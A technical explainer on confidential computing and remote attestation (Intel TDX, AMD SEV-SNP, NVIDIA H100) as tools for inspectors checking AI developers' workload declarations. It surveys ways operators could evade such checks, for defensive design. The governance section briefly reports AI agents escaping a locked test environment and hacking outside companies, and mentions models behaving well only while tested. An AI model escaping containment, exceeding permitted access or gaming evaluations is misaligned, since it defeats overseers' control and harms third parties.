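# GPU confidential computing and remote attestation for checking declared AI workloads

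## Workload declarations and what it takes to check one

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that let a processor run a program while keeping the program's memory out of reach of the machine's owner. Intel and AMD build these features into server processors, and NVIDIA offers a confidential-computing mode on its data-center GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI). The same chips support remote attestation, in which a chip takes a fingerprint of the software it starts, signs the fingerprint with its own secret key and sends the result over the network. Someone far away can then check which software the machine started without relying on the owner's word.

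Cloud companies sell GPU confidential computing with remote attestation as a privacy feature. AI governance researchers want to use it to help a regulator, an auditor or a rival state check what an AI developer claims to be running. The claim takes the form of a workload declaration, a statement of which code, model and data ran on which chips, when and for how long. The operator runs the chips and makes the declaration, and the inspector checks it. Much of the literature calls them the "prover" and the "verifier", terms from computer security.

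*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) gives a simple case, developed during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence. A company declares that its data center of 10,000 GPUs does only inference for a particular set of models, meaning that it uses finished models to answer requests and trains no new ones. It supplies a log as evidence. The inspector has the log and perhaps some signed reports from the chips, but no particular reason to believe either.

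### What goes into a declaration

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at RAND and elsewhere, proposes that organizations declare which large clusters of AI chips they own and how they use them. Ownership is less sensitive, since a data center's location is of little direct use to a competitor. A declaration of use would cover most of what an AI company would want to keep secret: model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), training and usage data, training code, and whatever else a particular check requires, such as intermediate results or figures on how hard the hardware was working.

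In Gloria Z's proposal, a log entry records that a certain server produced outputs Y from inputs X with model M at a certain time. The entry contains short cryptographic fingerprints of X, Y and M, which commit the operator to exact files without showing them. Baker and colleagues would instead put the files themselves into a sealed computation that releases only a small result, perhaps a bare "pass" or "fail".

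Dean and Larsen (November 2026), two researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, propose a more bureaucratic template in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each company would keep a database with one row per job, recording the GPU-hours, chip type, time window and user. Rows for inference would also include the model, the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and whether the output later feeds into training. Rows for research jobs would instead add the code, the datasets, and pointers to any jobs and AI agents the job started and to the agent, if any, that started it. The company would publish a summary, for example every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify it. In their invented example, a company spends 64% of its computing on research that makes models more capable and 19% on serving customers, while 7% sits idle.

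The two schemes differ in how well a chip could support them. A processor can record which program it loaded but not what the program was for, and Dean and Larsen's summary is mostly about purpose. They would sort jobs into "capabilities" and "non-capabilities" with a mixture of AI classification and human judgment, and they concede that a crisp definition is hard. An inference-only declaration is easier to support, because "this server loaded this model and this inference program" is close to something hardware can attest.

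### Why anyone would want one

A declaration is worth checking when some rule depends on it. Baker and colleagues list rules that governments might adopt: test the largest models for dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, filter certain inputs in deployment, stop developing a model while its risks are unmanageable, give other countries access to a named model, and keep weapons data out of training. These rules differ, but checking them takes much the same work, which is to establish what models, data and code an operator used and then run tests on them. Examining only the company's public products would not be enough, because a developer may run models that it never releases, and it may recognize a test and behave well until the test ends.

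The need is greater between rivals, because a state or company that holds back alone may only lose ground. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement entitled "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build what is needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its own agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside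 companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

On November 30, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. He also proposed principles for federal legislation, including mandatory audits and outside assessors who work inside companies. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) summarizes his essay, and the fuller Chinese edition, *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, gives his proposed limits on using new models for AI research. For the first 14 days after training, a company could not use a new model to make models more capable. For an initial period of 60 to 90 days, it could not use a markedly stronger model to improve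 the next one. The law might also cap computing for capability research, though Amodei preferred conditions on training and deploying models above set capability levels. Outsiders could not tell from a company's products whether it had kept to the 14-day limit. An inspector would need to know which models ran on the company's internal machines and what they were used for.

Governments have offered less that an inspector could use. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies that signed a voluntary White House accord in September agreed on December 3 to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the accord does not require the companies to report anything to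 a regulator, and no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents. The US and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached an understanding in November that humans must stay involved in military decisions made with AI, but that no written statement from the talks contains it and that Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation". Lee and Hedlin expect binding, verifiable agreements to take both countries a long time.

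ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a slowdown might not need an agreement with China. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be thirteen or fourteen behind if they could not closely follow American work, so slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones. If that is right, inspecting foreign data centers is less urgent. An American regulator that capped research computing would still have to find out whether American companies obeyed.

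Lifland (2026) argues more broadly, in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, that nearly every rule short of switching off the GPUs needs verified declarations of computing use, including rules that never mention computing. For example, if a law requires only that a company monitor its models for misbehavior, the company can comply on the machines the auditor sees and run the same models unmonitored on others. Lifland's point holds for any rule that an operator can break on an unwatched machine, which includes most rules. However, David (in Somerville), who says he is not an expert, concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that the verification tools are not ready to deploy, and that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down. He thinks better tools would allow the data centers to be turned on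 again.

### Accurate, within the rules, complete

An inspector has to determine whether the log from the 10,000-GPU data center is accurate, whether the work it records is allowed, and whether anything is missing. Gloria Z calls these properties accuracy, policy-adherence and completeness.

A workload log can fail in three ways. It might be inaccurate, for example by naming a different model from the one that ran or by overstating how much computing a job took, which leaves room to hide other work. It might accurately record forbidden work, such as running a model without the required approval or safety filters, because the operator hopes nobody will notice. Or it might be accurate and list only permitted work, but omit a job that matters.

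Baker and colleagues reach nearly the same division by logic. If all declared large-scale uses comply with the rules, and there are no undeclared large-scale uses, then every large-scale use complies. They divide each condition into two subgoals, for four in total.

| Question | Subgoal in Baker and colleagues | In the 10,000-GPU data center |
|---|---|---|
| Is it accurate? | 1.A: the declared work took place as declared | The servers ran the listed model on the declared inputs |
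| Does it follow the rules? | 1.B: the declared models, data and code have the required properties | The listed model passed its tests and its safeguards were in place |
| Is it complete for known machines? | 2.A: no large undeclared use of declared clusters | None of the 10,000 GPUs was training a model on the side |
| Is it complete for all machines? | 2.B: no large undeclared clusters | The company has no second data center that it failed to mention |

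Dividing the problem into subgoals shows where an inspection scheme is weakest. An operator who intends to cheat will choose the subgoal where detection is least likely, so the scheme's overall chance of detecting cheating is about min(*p*₁ₐ, *p*₁ᵦ, *p*₂ₐ, *p*₂ᵦ), where each *p* is the chance of detection for one subgoal. If an inspector would catch a false log 95% of the time but a hidden data center only 20% of the time, the overall chance is about 20%, and more work on the log will not raise it. This approximation ignores operators who spread a violation thinly over several subgoals. To guard against that, Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, such as setting the threshold for each part at half the threshold for the whole.

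How complete a log must be depends on the rule it is used to check. Gloria Z supposes that each of the data center's 10,000 GPUs does 10¹⁵ operations per second and that the operator diverts 1% of the total. The diverted 10¹⁷ operations per second would take 116 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the "strict threshold" in MIRI's draft treaty. (She gives about 100 days and calls the calculation very rough.) Baker and colleagues would not count this diversion as large-scale, because their framework concerns thousands of chips running for months and 1% of the data center is 100 chips. Dean and Larsen think that robust auditing could hold the error in a company's disclosure to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat. That error might be tolerable under the cap they discuss, which limits capabilities computing to 15% of a company's total. In the data center, however, 6% is 600 GPUs, enough to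 pass MIRI's threshold in under three weeks.

### Hashes, signatures and attestation reports

The cryptography is ordinary, and most of it is decades older than AI governance. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, changing one bit gives a completely different string, and with a sound function nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share a hash. An operator can therefore publish a model's hash while keeping the weights private. If the inspector's program later hashes the weights inside a sealed environment and gets the same string, the operator has not swapped the file. The hash identifies the file but can't be used to learn what the model can do. It also covers only the data fed into it, and Gloria Z warns that a careless scheme, such as one that underspecifies the order of the values, could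 let two quite different models share a hash.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed it and that nobody has altered it since. A certificate is a signed statement, from a party one already trusts, that a given public key belongs to a given chip. The key that signs a certificate can have its own certificate, and the resulting certificate chain ends at a root key, which for these chips belongs to the manufacturer. Without the chain, as Gloria Z puts it, one knows only that some key signed the hash.

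A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's owner is not meant to read or alter. Early versions protected one small, specially written program. Newer server processors can protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, which is then called a confidential virtual machine. The hypervisor, the software that divides a physical server into virtual ones, still allocates this machine's memory but can read only encrypted data there. Large AI models do not fit in a processor's memory, so the protection has to extend to the GPUs.

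As the protected machine starts, the chip records measurements, which are hashes of the software and configuration it loads. An attestation report is a set of these measurements signed with a key tied to one physical chip. The inspector requests a report by sending a fresh random number, which the chip includes so that the operator cannot pass off an old report as new. The inspector then follows the signature up the certificate chain to the manufacturer and compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes that the approved software should produce.

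In the inference-only data center, the inspector would learn from a valid report that a particular chip started a particular inference program. This is better evidence than a log the operator wrote itself. But the report describes the machine's state only at launch, and a program that loads properly can misbehave later. The report is also credible only if the trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware, firmware and software it depends on, works correctly.

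### The customer and the inspector

The designers of confidential computing had cloud customers in mind, such as a hospital that rents a server to analyze patient records and worries that the cloud company, or one dishonest administrator there, will read them. The hospital chose the program, so it already knows what the measurement should be and needs only a report that the program is running unaltered in a protected area. It doesn't need to know what else the cloud company does with its machines. Someone with physical access could still attack the chip, but locked cages and security cameras make that unlikely, and the company would risk its business by allowing it.

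An inspector is in a worse position because the operator of the 10,000 GPUs owns the machines and also wrote or chose the software. A matching hash shows only that the program is the one the operator named. That is of little use until someone has read the source code and confirmed that the running program was built from it, and a company may well consider its source code a trade secret.

Even a perfect attestation report on one confidential virtual machine doesn't cover others on the same hardware. The operator controls the hypervisor and can use it to start a second confidential virtual machine with a different model and no monitoring. The two are isolated from each other by design, so neither can detect what the other is doing. This wouldn't harm the hospital, but it means the inspector can't tell from the report whether the operator declared every workload. The operator can do this without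 breaking any of the chip's protections.

Gloria Z describes the dishonest party in ordinary confidential computing as a provider that wants to cut corners for commercial reasons. In a treaty, the dishonest party may be a nation-state, which can prepare the chips before any inspector arrives, use its intelligence services and pressure a manufacturer. The inspector's own government may be able to pressure the manufacturer too. Baker and colleagues note that, between the United States and China, an inspector may well distrust the companies that designed and made the other side's chips. Gloria Z thinks it is probably unacceptable to rely only on chip vendors from one country.

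The operator, for its part, may fear that inspection is a cover for stealing its models. Confidential computing can guard against this, a use close to its original purpose. Both sides can read a test program in advance, then give it encrypted inputs, with the operator supplying its model and the inspector its test questions. They get back only a signed result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software.

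Gloria Z hopes that the commercial market will pay for much of what an inspector needs. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and a smaller company, Tinfoil, have designed AI services in which the user's software checks an attestation report before it sends any data, and an auditor would perform almost the same check. She admits that a company gains little from making such a service secure against a determined state. Baker and colleagues are more pessimistic about the chips. They expect that, without a major effort that might include replacing millions of chips, design flaws that can't be fixed will let operators get around the checks. They therefore treat the chips' security features as one of six layers of evidence, along with network taps, power and other physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence work.

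## How a confidential virtual machine records the software it starts

A confidential virtual machine records the software it starts through a process called measured boot. Each piece of software hashes the next piece before starting it, and the chip stores the result where later software cannot erase it. An inspector checking an operator's claim that a server runs a certain inference program therefore does not have to rely on the program's description of itself. Logging in to the server would prove little, because doctored software can display whatever its author wants.

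### From power-on to the first program

A computer starts in stages, and each stage loads the next. The processor begins with code in read-only memory, which loads the firmware. The firmware sets up the memory and the attached devices, then loads the bootloader, a small program that finds the kernel. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls all access to the hardware and starts ordinary programs, such as the inference program.

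A server that hosts a confidential virtual machine goes through these stages twice. First, the physical machine boots and starts the hypervisor. Then the hypervisor starts the virtual machine, which has its own virtual firmware, bootloader, kernel and programs. The inspector is mostly interested in the second boot, because the chip's protections should hold even if the operator has tampered with the hypervisor.

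In a measured boot, before running the bootloader, the firmware hashes it and records the hash. The bootloader does the same for the kernel, and the kernel can do the same for the first program. Each stage must be hashed before it runs, because a malicious kernel that was already running could alter the result. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), also known as RFC 9334, adds that the bootloader must be unable to change what the previous stage recorded about it. RFC 9334 is a general framework for attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Under this framework, the earlier stage can meet the condition by either signing its record or putting it in tamper-proof storage. Confidential virtual machines mainly use tamper-proof storage.

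No earlier stage exists to measure the first one, so the manufacturer has to vouch for it. Security engineers call this first stage the root of trust.

Measured boot only records the software that a machine starts, so that someone else can check the record. Unlike Secure Boot, a common feature that refuses to load software without a valid signature, measured boot still starts a tampered kernel.

### The extend rule

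The record sits in a measurement register, a small fixed-size store that the chip protects. If software could overwrite the register, a malicious kernel could wipe out the evidence of its own loading. Software can therefore only extend it, according to the rule

new register = H(old register ‖ H(component))

where H is a hash function and ‖ means "followed by". On Intel's processors H is SHA-384, a standard function whose output is 48 bytes long. The Linux kernel documentation describes the effect for a programmer: reading a run-time register returns its current value, while writing 48 bytes to it extends the value instead of replacing it.

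Suppose a register starts at zero and the machine loads firmware F, bootloader B and kernel K. The register then takes three values in turn:

R₁ = H(0 ‖ H(F))
R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ H(B))
R₃ = H(R₂ ‖ H(K))

SHA-384 values are 96 characters long, so this example uses small numbers for clarity. Suppose the hashes of the three components are 12, 45 and 30. Instead of computing the outer hash, we multiply the old register value by 7, add the component's hash, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97.

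| What the machine loads | After step 1 | After step 2 | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved firmware (12), bootloader (45), kernel (30) | 12 | 32 | 60 |
| Altered firmware (13), same bootloader and kernel | 13 | 39 | 12 |
| Same firmware and bootloader, altered kernel (31) | 12 | 32 | 61 |
| Approved components, with kernel before bootloader | 12 | 17 | 67 |

Each register value depends on the one before it, so altering the firmware changes every later value. Reordering the components also changes the final value, whereas a sum of the hashes would be the same in any order.

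An attacker could defeat the toy sum by loading the altered firmware and then a fourth component with the hash 73. Seven times 12 plus 73 is 157, which leaves 60, the approved value. With SHA-384, nobody knows a practical way to find a component that returns the register to a chosen value.

An inspector cannot determine from the final register value alone which components produced it, so the machine also keeps an event log that lists the components and their hashes in the order they loaded. The log needs no special protection because the inspector applies the extend rule to its entries and checks that the result equals the register value. If an operator edits the log, the two will not match.

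The rule comes from the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most business computers. Sathyanarayanan (2025), an Intel engineer, compares Intel's registers to the TPM's in a proposed change to the Linux kernel. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the TPM does not collect measurements itself, so another component has to supply them. The same is true of Intel's run-time registers. A doctored bootloader could record the hash of the approved kernel and then start a different one, but this would not help the operator, because the firmware would already have recorded the doctored bootloader. The false entry goes unnoticed only if every earlier stage matches its approved version and one of them has a flaw that lets an attacker take it over.

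### How Intel and AMD isolate the machine

Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is Secure Encrypted Virtualization-Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP).

Intel puts its own software, the TDX module, between the hypervisor and the protected machine. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, the module runs in a new processor mode and in a reserved range of memory. The hypervisor has to call the module's functions to start or run a protected machine. Intel's (2025) specification of the module describes several protections. The memory controller encrypts each machine's private memory with a temporary key. The hypervisor assigns the key's number but never has access to the key. One bit in each memory address marks it as private or shared, and the protected machine uses shared memory to exchange data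 with the hypervisor and with devices. When an interrupt returns the processor to the hypervisor, the module first saves the protected machine's processor state in encrypted memory and loads artificial values in its place.

The hypervisor builds the machine by giving the module the machine's first pages of memory, which typically hold the virtual firmware and some blank working space. The module measures these pages into a launch register, MRTD, and fixes its value once the hypervisor declares the machine complete. Software inside the machine can read MRTD but cannot change it. Most of the machine's code loads later, so MRTD identifies little more than the firmware. To record the later code, TDX provides four run-time measurement registers (RTMRs), which software inside the machine extends as it loads the bootloader, the kernel and later software.

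AMD gives the module's job to a security processor, a small separate core on the same chip. It measures the machine's initial memory at launch and signs reports on request. The hardware encrypts each machine's memory and keeps a table of which machine owns each page, so the hypervisor cannot write to a page or swap it for another undetected. SEV-SNP has no counterpart to Intel's run-time registers. To have attestation cover the kernel, a designer can place the kernel's hash in the measured firmware, or run a software TPM inside the protected machine at a higher privilege level than the operating system.

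The software's designer decides how much the record covers beyond the kernel. Tinfoil, the private AI service, puts the fingerprint of a configuration file into the kernel's start-up command. According to Gloria Z, the first program to run after the kernel then enforces the file's requirements, collects reports from attached devices such as GPUs, and adds the outcome to the report that the processor signs. The launch measurement therefore identifies the program that makes these later checks.

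### From registers to a signed report

TDX produces a signed report in two steps. Software inside the protected machine requests a local report from the module, which contains the machine's measurements, the module's own measurements and a short value that the software supplies. The processor seals the report with a secret key that never leaves it, so the report can't be verified on any other machine. A small Intel program called the Quoting Enclave, which runs in its own protected area outside the virtual machine, has the processor check the seal, then signs the contents with an attestation key. Intel calls the result a quote.

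*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), a paper on protecting AI programs that run on confidential GPUs, describes the certificates behind that signature. Intel certifies a second key, which signs the attestation key, and the recipient checks this chain using Intel's online certificate service.

The inspector can use the module's own measurements to identify which version of Intel's software was enforcing the isolation. According to an Intel white paper, a loader checks Intel's signature on the module and records the module's hash and security version number in hardware registers before loading it.

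The value the software supplies for the report is usually a public key, and the matching private key stays inside the protected machine. Without such a key, an operator could run approved software on one server and modified software on another, and use the first server to produce every report the inspector requests. If the inspector encrypts all further messages with the key in the report, only the machine that produced the report can read them.

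### A request from start to finish

RFC 9334 defines a role for each party in this exchange. The server is the Attester, and its report is Evidence. A Verifier checks the Evidence and issues an Attestation Result, which a Relying Party uses to make a decision. An Endorser, usually the chip manufacturer, vouches for the server's signing key. The term "verifier" can be confusing because the AI governance literature uses it for the inspector, who is the Relying Party in the RFC. The RFC's Verifier is the attestation service.

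A request from an inspector to a server might go as follows.

1. The inspector sends the server a fresh random number, called a nonce.
2. Software in the confidential virtual machine hashes the nonce together with its public key and passes the result to the chip as the supplied value. It gets back a signed report and sends it to the inspector.
3. The inspector forwards the report to an attestation service.
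4. The service checks the certificate chain, confirms that the manufacturer has not revoked any certificate in it, and compares the measurements and firmware versions with its reference values.
5. The service signs its result. The inspector confirms that the report contains the right nonce and decides whether to accept it.

Birkholz and colleagues call this the background-check model, because it resembles an employer contacting a job applicant's old university. In their passport model, the server gets the result from the attestation service, keeps it and shows it to anyone who asks. This saves work when many parties want the same result, but the operator's server handles the result, and an inspector needs another nonce to tell how old it is. The RFC also allows an inspector who distrusts outside services to act as their own Verifier.

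Sokolov (2026) tested the nonce in a small experiment reported in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*. He used a software-emulated TPM on one workstation and extended four of its registers in a simulated boot, the last with a stand-in for an AI model's hash. Each signed report also covered a fresh nonce and the hash of a record of an AI agent's actions. The checking program accepted a fresh report from the approved state. When Sokolov extended a different stand-in into the last register, the signature was still valid but the registers no longer matched the reference. The check failed when he sent the old report in answer to a new nonce, and when he paired the valid report with a forged agent record. The experiment shows that the protocol's logic works but, as Sokolov acknowledges, an emulator can't show that real hardware would keep its keys safe.

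### How old the evidence is

A nonce shows that a report was signed recently, but the machine may have made the measurements in it long before. Suppose a server booted 40 days ago, and an attestation service sends it a nonce and receives the signed report two seconds later. The report passes the nonce check, but its measurement of the kernel is 40 days old.

The RFC gives a way to bound the age:

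age of a measurement ≤ (time received − time nonce sent) + (time signed − time measured)

The service reads the first two times from its own clock, and the server reads the other two from its clock. The clocks need not agree because the sum uses only differences between times. In the example, the bound is two seconds plus 40 days. The 40 days come from the server's clock, however, and Birkholz and colleagues note that many trusted execution environments have no clock and must use one outside the protected area. In a data center, the operator controls that outside clock.

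Nonces also become harder to manage at scale. If the data center's 10,000 GPUs are installed eight to a server, the inspector must issue and track 1,250 nonces for each round of checks. The RFC's alternative is a periodic broadcast of a single identifier, which every server includes in its next report. But an operator who can delay the broadcast on its way to the attestation service can make the service accept old reports as current. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that securing the delivery channel doesn't prevent delays.

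### Where the reference values come from

The attestation service can recognize approved software only if someone has supplied the approved hashes. Intel and AMD can supply hashes for their own firmware, and a Linux distributor can supply one for a standard kernel. The operator, who probably wrote the inference program, supplies its hash. An inspector would want to compile the source code independently and compare the resulting hash with the operator's.

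That works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. Every compiler, library and build script has to be fixed to an exact version. Gloria Z says that full reproducibility is not yet common because small differences often appear between builds. Companies commonly have an outside service, such as GitHub's build system, compile the program and sign a statement linking the file to its source. The inspector must then trust that service as well.

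The comparison can allow more than one value. For example, a service might accept any of five approved kernels, or the firmware version that fixed a known flaw and any later one. The list of accepted values must be kept up to date. Gloria Z argues that when a manufacturer patches a vulnerability, the auditor should immediately treat machines on the old version as insecure.

Checking the software does not identify the server, so an inspector also needs a list of the keys that belong to the declared chips. Otherwise a compliant server in another building could supply a valid report. Birkholz and colleagues give the similar example of a company that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer.

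### What a valid report proves

If the signature, nonce and measurements all check out, and nobody has broken the chip's protections, the inspector knows that a genuine processor with the listed firmware versions loaded software with these hashes in this order. The inspector also knows that the chip signed the report after receiving the nonce.

The report does not prove that the software is correct. An approved inference program can contain a bug that skips the safety filter and still produce the approved hash. Measurements can also miss things that change a program's behavior. Gloria Z cites a security audit of WhatsApp's private AI service by Trail of Bits, which stressed that designers must measure feature flags, environment variables and launch arguments as well as code. If an unmeasured setting can turn off logging, an operator can use it without changing the report. An inspector must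 also check the virtual machine's own configuration. For example, TDX has a debugging mode that lets the hypervisor modify a machine's memory, so the inspector must confirm that this mode is off even when every software hash matches.

The attestation report also does not prove that the machine stayed unchanged after launch. An attacker who takes over the kernel can modify programs, replace shared libraries or edit configuration files. Sometimes no attack is needed, because, as Schambach and colleagues point out, an administrator of Kubernetes, the standard software for managing programs across many servers, can open a session inside a confidential virtual machine and act there with full privileges. In a declared data center, that administrator works for the operator.

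Intel's specification allows the operator to update the TDX module while protected machines keep running, and to move a running machine to another server. A signed report therefore doesn't establish which chip the machine is using later. Moving a machine requires a helper virtual machine, which TDX records in a separate measurement register, so an inspector could reject any machine with a helper attached.

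Designers can extend the record to cover software that runs after boot. In the system that Schambach and colleagues built, the boot process measures an extra component loaded into the kernel. This component hashes each AI program as it runs and sends the signed hash to a separate service, which releases the decryption keys for the program's data only if the hash is on its approved list. The system also disables the kernel's tools for dumping memory, so an administrator inside the machine cannot use them to copy the program's data. Sokolov mentions Keylime, which repeatedly requests new TPM reports from a server and compares them with reference values.

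Both approaches still depend on the kernel. An attacker who controls the kernel cannot remove hashes already in a register, but can start new programs without adding their hashes.

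## How an NVIDIA GPU proves its identity and settings

The measurement registers in an Intel or AMD processor cover only the virtual machine. An inference program in that machine sends most of its arithmetic to a GPU, which has its own memory, firmware and management processors. An operator could attach a GPU with its protections switched off, and the hashes in the processor's report might not change. NVIDIA's data-center GPUs therefore sign a report of their own. NVIDIA introduced this feature in 2023 with the Hopper-generation H100, and its newer Blackwell GPUs also have it.

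NVIDIA has published only outlines of how this works inside the chip. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed the H100's design by recording the traffic between NVIDIA's software and a GPU and matching it against the company's patents and talks. They could not observe the chip's internal processors directly, so they inferred some details of which processor does what.

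### From the fused key to running firmware

At the factory, NVIDIA burns a different private key, called the Device Identity Key, into fuses on each GPU, and nobody can change it afterwards. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for the matching public key, so an outsider can tell a genuine GPU from an imitation.

When the GPU starts, its processors run only firmware that carries NVIDIA's signature. They start in a fixed order.

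1. The Foundation Security Processor comes first. Permanent code in the chip checks the signature on its firmware, and on some boards a separate controller made by Microchip checks it as well.
2. The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU's memory and other resources. Its firmware comes with the NVIDIA driver, the software in the virtual machine's kernel that operates the GPU. The driver first places this firmware in ordinary memory, where the operator could tamper with it. The Foundation Security Processor copies the first part into the GPU and checks the signature before running it, and that part then loads and checks the rest.
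3. SEC2, a processor that handles security tasks, comes last. It decrypts and checks some of the commands that arrive from the driver.

According to NVIDIA's patents, SEC2 signs attestation reports, but NVIDIA engineers said in a talk that the Foundation Security Processor does. Gu and colleagues think this discrepancy does not affect security, because both processors are inside the part of the chip that the design has to trust anyway.

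The confidential-computing mode is a setting stored on the GPU board. The operator can change it, but the change takes effect only after a reset that wipes the GPU's memory, so nobody can turn the mode off and then read what a protected program left behind. With the mode on, a firewall blocks the routes that the physical server's software normally uses to inspect and control the GPU. To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues read the H100's entire 16-megabyte window of control registers in about 4.2 million four-byte reads. The share of reads that returned a value fell from 7.94% with the mode off to 0.02%, or 1,042 fields, with it on. NVIDIA has not documented what most control registers do, and Gu and colleagues want the company to explain why these fields have to stay readable.

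### An encrypted session with the driver

As the GSP starts, the driver opens a session with it using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices and agreeing on encryption keys. The two sides agree on a master secret and derive 44 keys from it. Six keys protect traffic with the GSP, six protect traffic with SEC2, and the other 32 are for the copy engines, the circuits that move data into and out of the GPU. An H100 has eight copy engines for secure transfers, and each has separate keys for the two directions and for kernel and ordinary programs (8 × 2 × 2 = 32).

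If the driver shuts down, these keys disappear, and the GPU will not open a new session until a reset has wiped its memory. An inspector should then request a new report, because the old one describes the GPU as it was before the reset.

### Five certificates and a signed report

The GPU does not sign its reports with the Device Identity Key. It mixes its fused secret with measurements of certain firmware to derive a second key pair, the attestation key, so different firmware yields a different key. If a flaw in one firmware version leaked the attestation key, the next version's key would still be safe, provided that the fused secret had not leaked too. The Device Identity Key signs a certificate for the attestation key. That certificate is the first of five:

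| Certificate | What it identifies | Where the checking program gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The key that signs this GPU's reports | The GPU |
| Device identity | This particular GPU | The GPU |
| Provisioner | The NVIDIA authority that certified the GPU | The driver |
| Model | An intermediate NVIDIA authority | The driver |
| Root | NVIDIA's top-level authority | The driver, but the program substitutes its own copy |

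The program that checks the chain can run inside the confidential virtual machine or on a remote server. It replaces the root certificate because a doctored driver could otherwise supply a false chain ending at a false root. It then checks the signatures and asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. Revocation matters because the GPU's own certificates may never expire in practice. In a sample result from Intel (2026), the GPU's chain is valid until December 31, 9999. If someone extracted a GPU's fused key, revoking the certificate would be NVIDIA's only way to stop others from accepting the key.

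If the chain is sound, the program requests the report and checks its signature and nonce. The report has 64 measurement slots, each holding a hash, and a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions. As on Intel's processors, the GPU can extend a measurement but cannot overwrite it. NVIDIA measures selected registers that show whether the GPU has finished configuring itself for confidential computing. Hashing every register and all of the GPU's memory would be impractical because nobody could work out the expected values in advance.

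### NVIDIA's reference values and the ready state

NVIDIA publishes the reference values in signed files called reference integrity manifests. The driver and the GPU's built-in firmware (the VBIOS) are released separately, so each release of either has its own manifest. The checking program reads the two version numbers from the report and downloads the matching manifests. It checks their signatures and whether NVIDIA has revoked the certificates behind them, then merges the values into one list. If any measurement doesn't match its allowed values, the GPU fails the check.

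Most of the GPU's firmware is closed-source, so an inspector cannot compile it independently. A match between the GPU's firmware measurements and NVIDIA's reference values shows that the GPU runs the firmware NVIDIA released, but the inspector has to trust NVIDIA that the firmware does what it should.

After a successful check, software in the virtual machine switches the GPU to a ready state. Until then, the GPU will not run programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computing on its GPUs. But in a declared data center, the operator chose that software and could leave out the check. The inspector therefore needs to see the GPU's evidence, or a signed result from a trusted service, because a GPU can be working without having been checked.

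### How data reaches the GPU

A GPU normally reads a server's memory directly. It can't read the private memory of a confidential virtual machine on current systems, so data has to pass through a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both the virtual machine and the GPU can use. The operator can read this buffer too. A block of model weights takes the following route:

1. NVIDIA's software in the virtual machine encrypts the block in private memory with one of the session keys and adds a tag that will reveal any alteration.
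2. It copies the encrypted block into the staging buffer.
3. A copy engine fetches the block, checks the tag and decrypts the data into the compute protected region, the part of the GPU's memory that the firewall closes to outsiders.
4. The GPU's arithmetic units work on the decrypted data. The hardware stops them from writing anything outside the protected region.

Results return by the same route. Each channel also keeps a counter that changes with every message, so if the operator resends an old encrypted block, the tag no longer matches.

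Gu and colleagues examined six kinds of traffic between the virtual machine and an H100. The message contents they could inspect were mostly well protected, but some of the metadata was not. When the driver sends a command to the GSP, it encrypts the command but leaves the queue's pointers and headers readable. The table that lists their locations begins with its own address, so an attacker can easily find it by checking the start of each 4,096-byte page in the server's memory for a number that matches the page's address. With access to the pointers, the attacker can see when the driver issues commands and might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder them.

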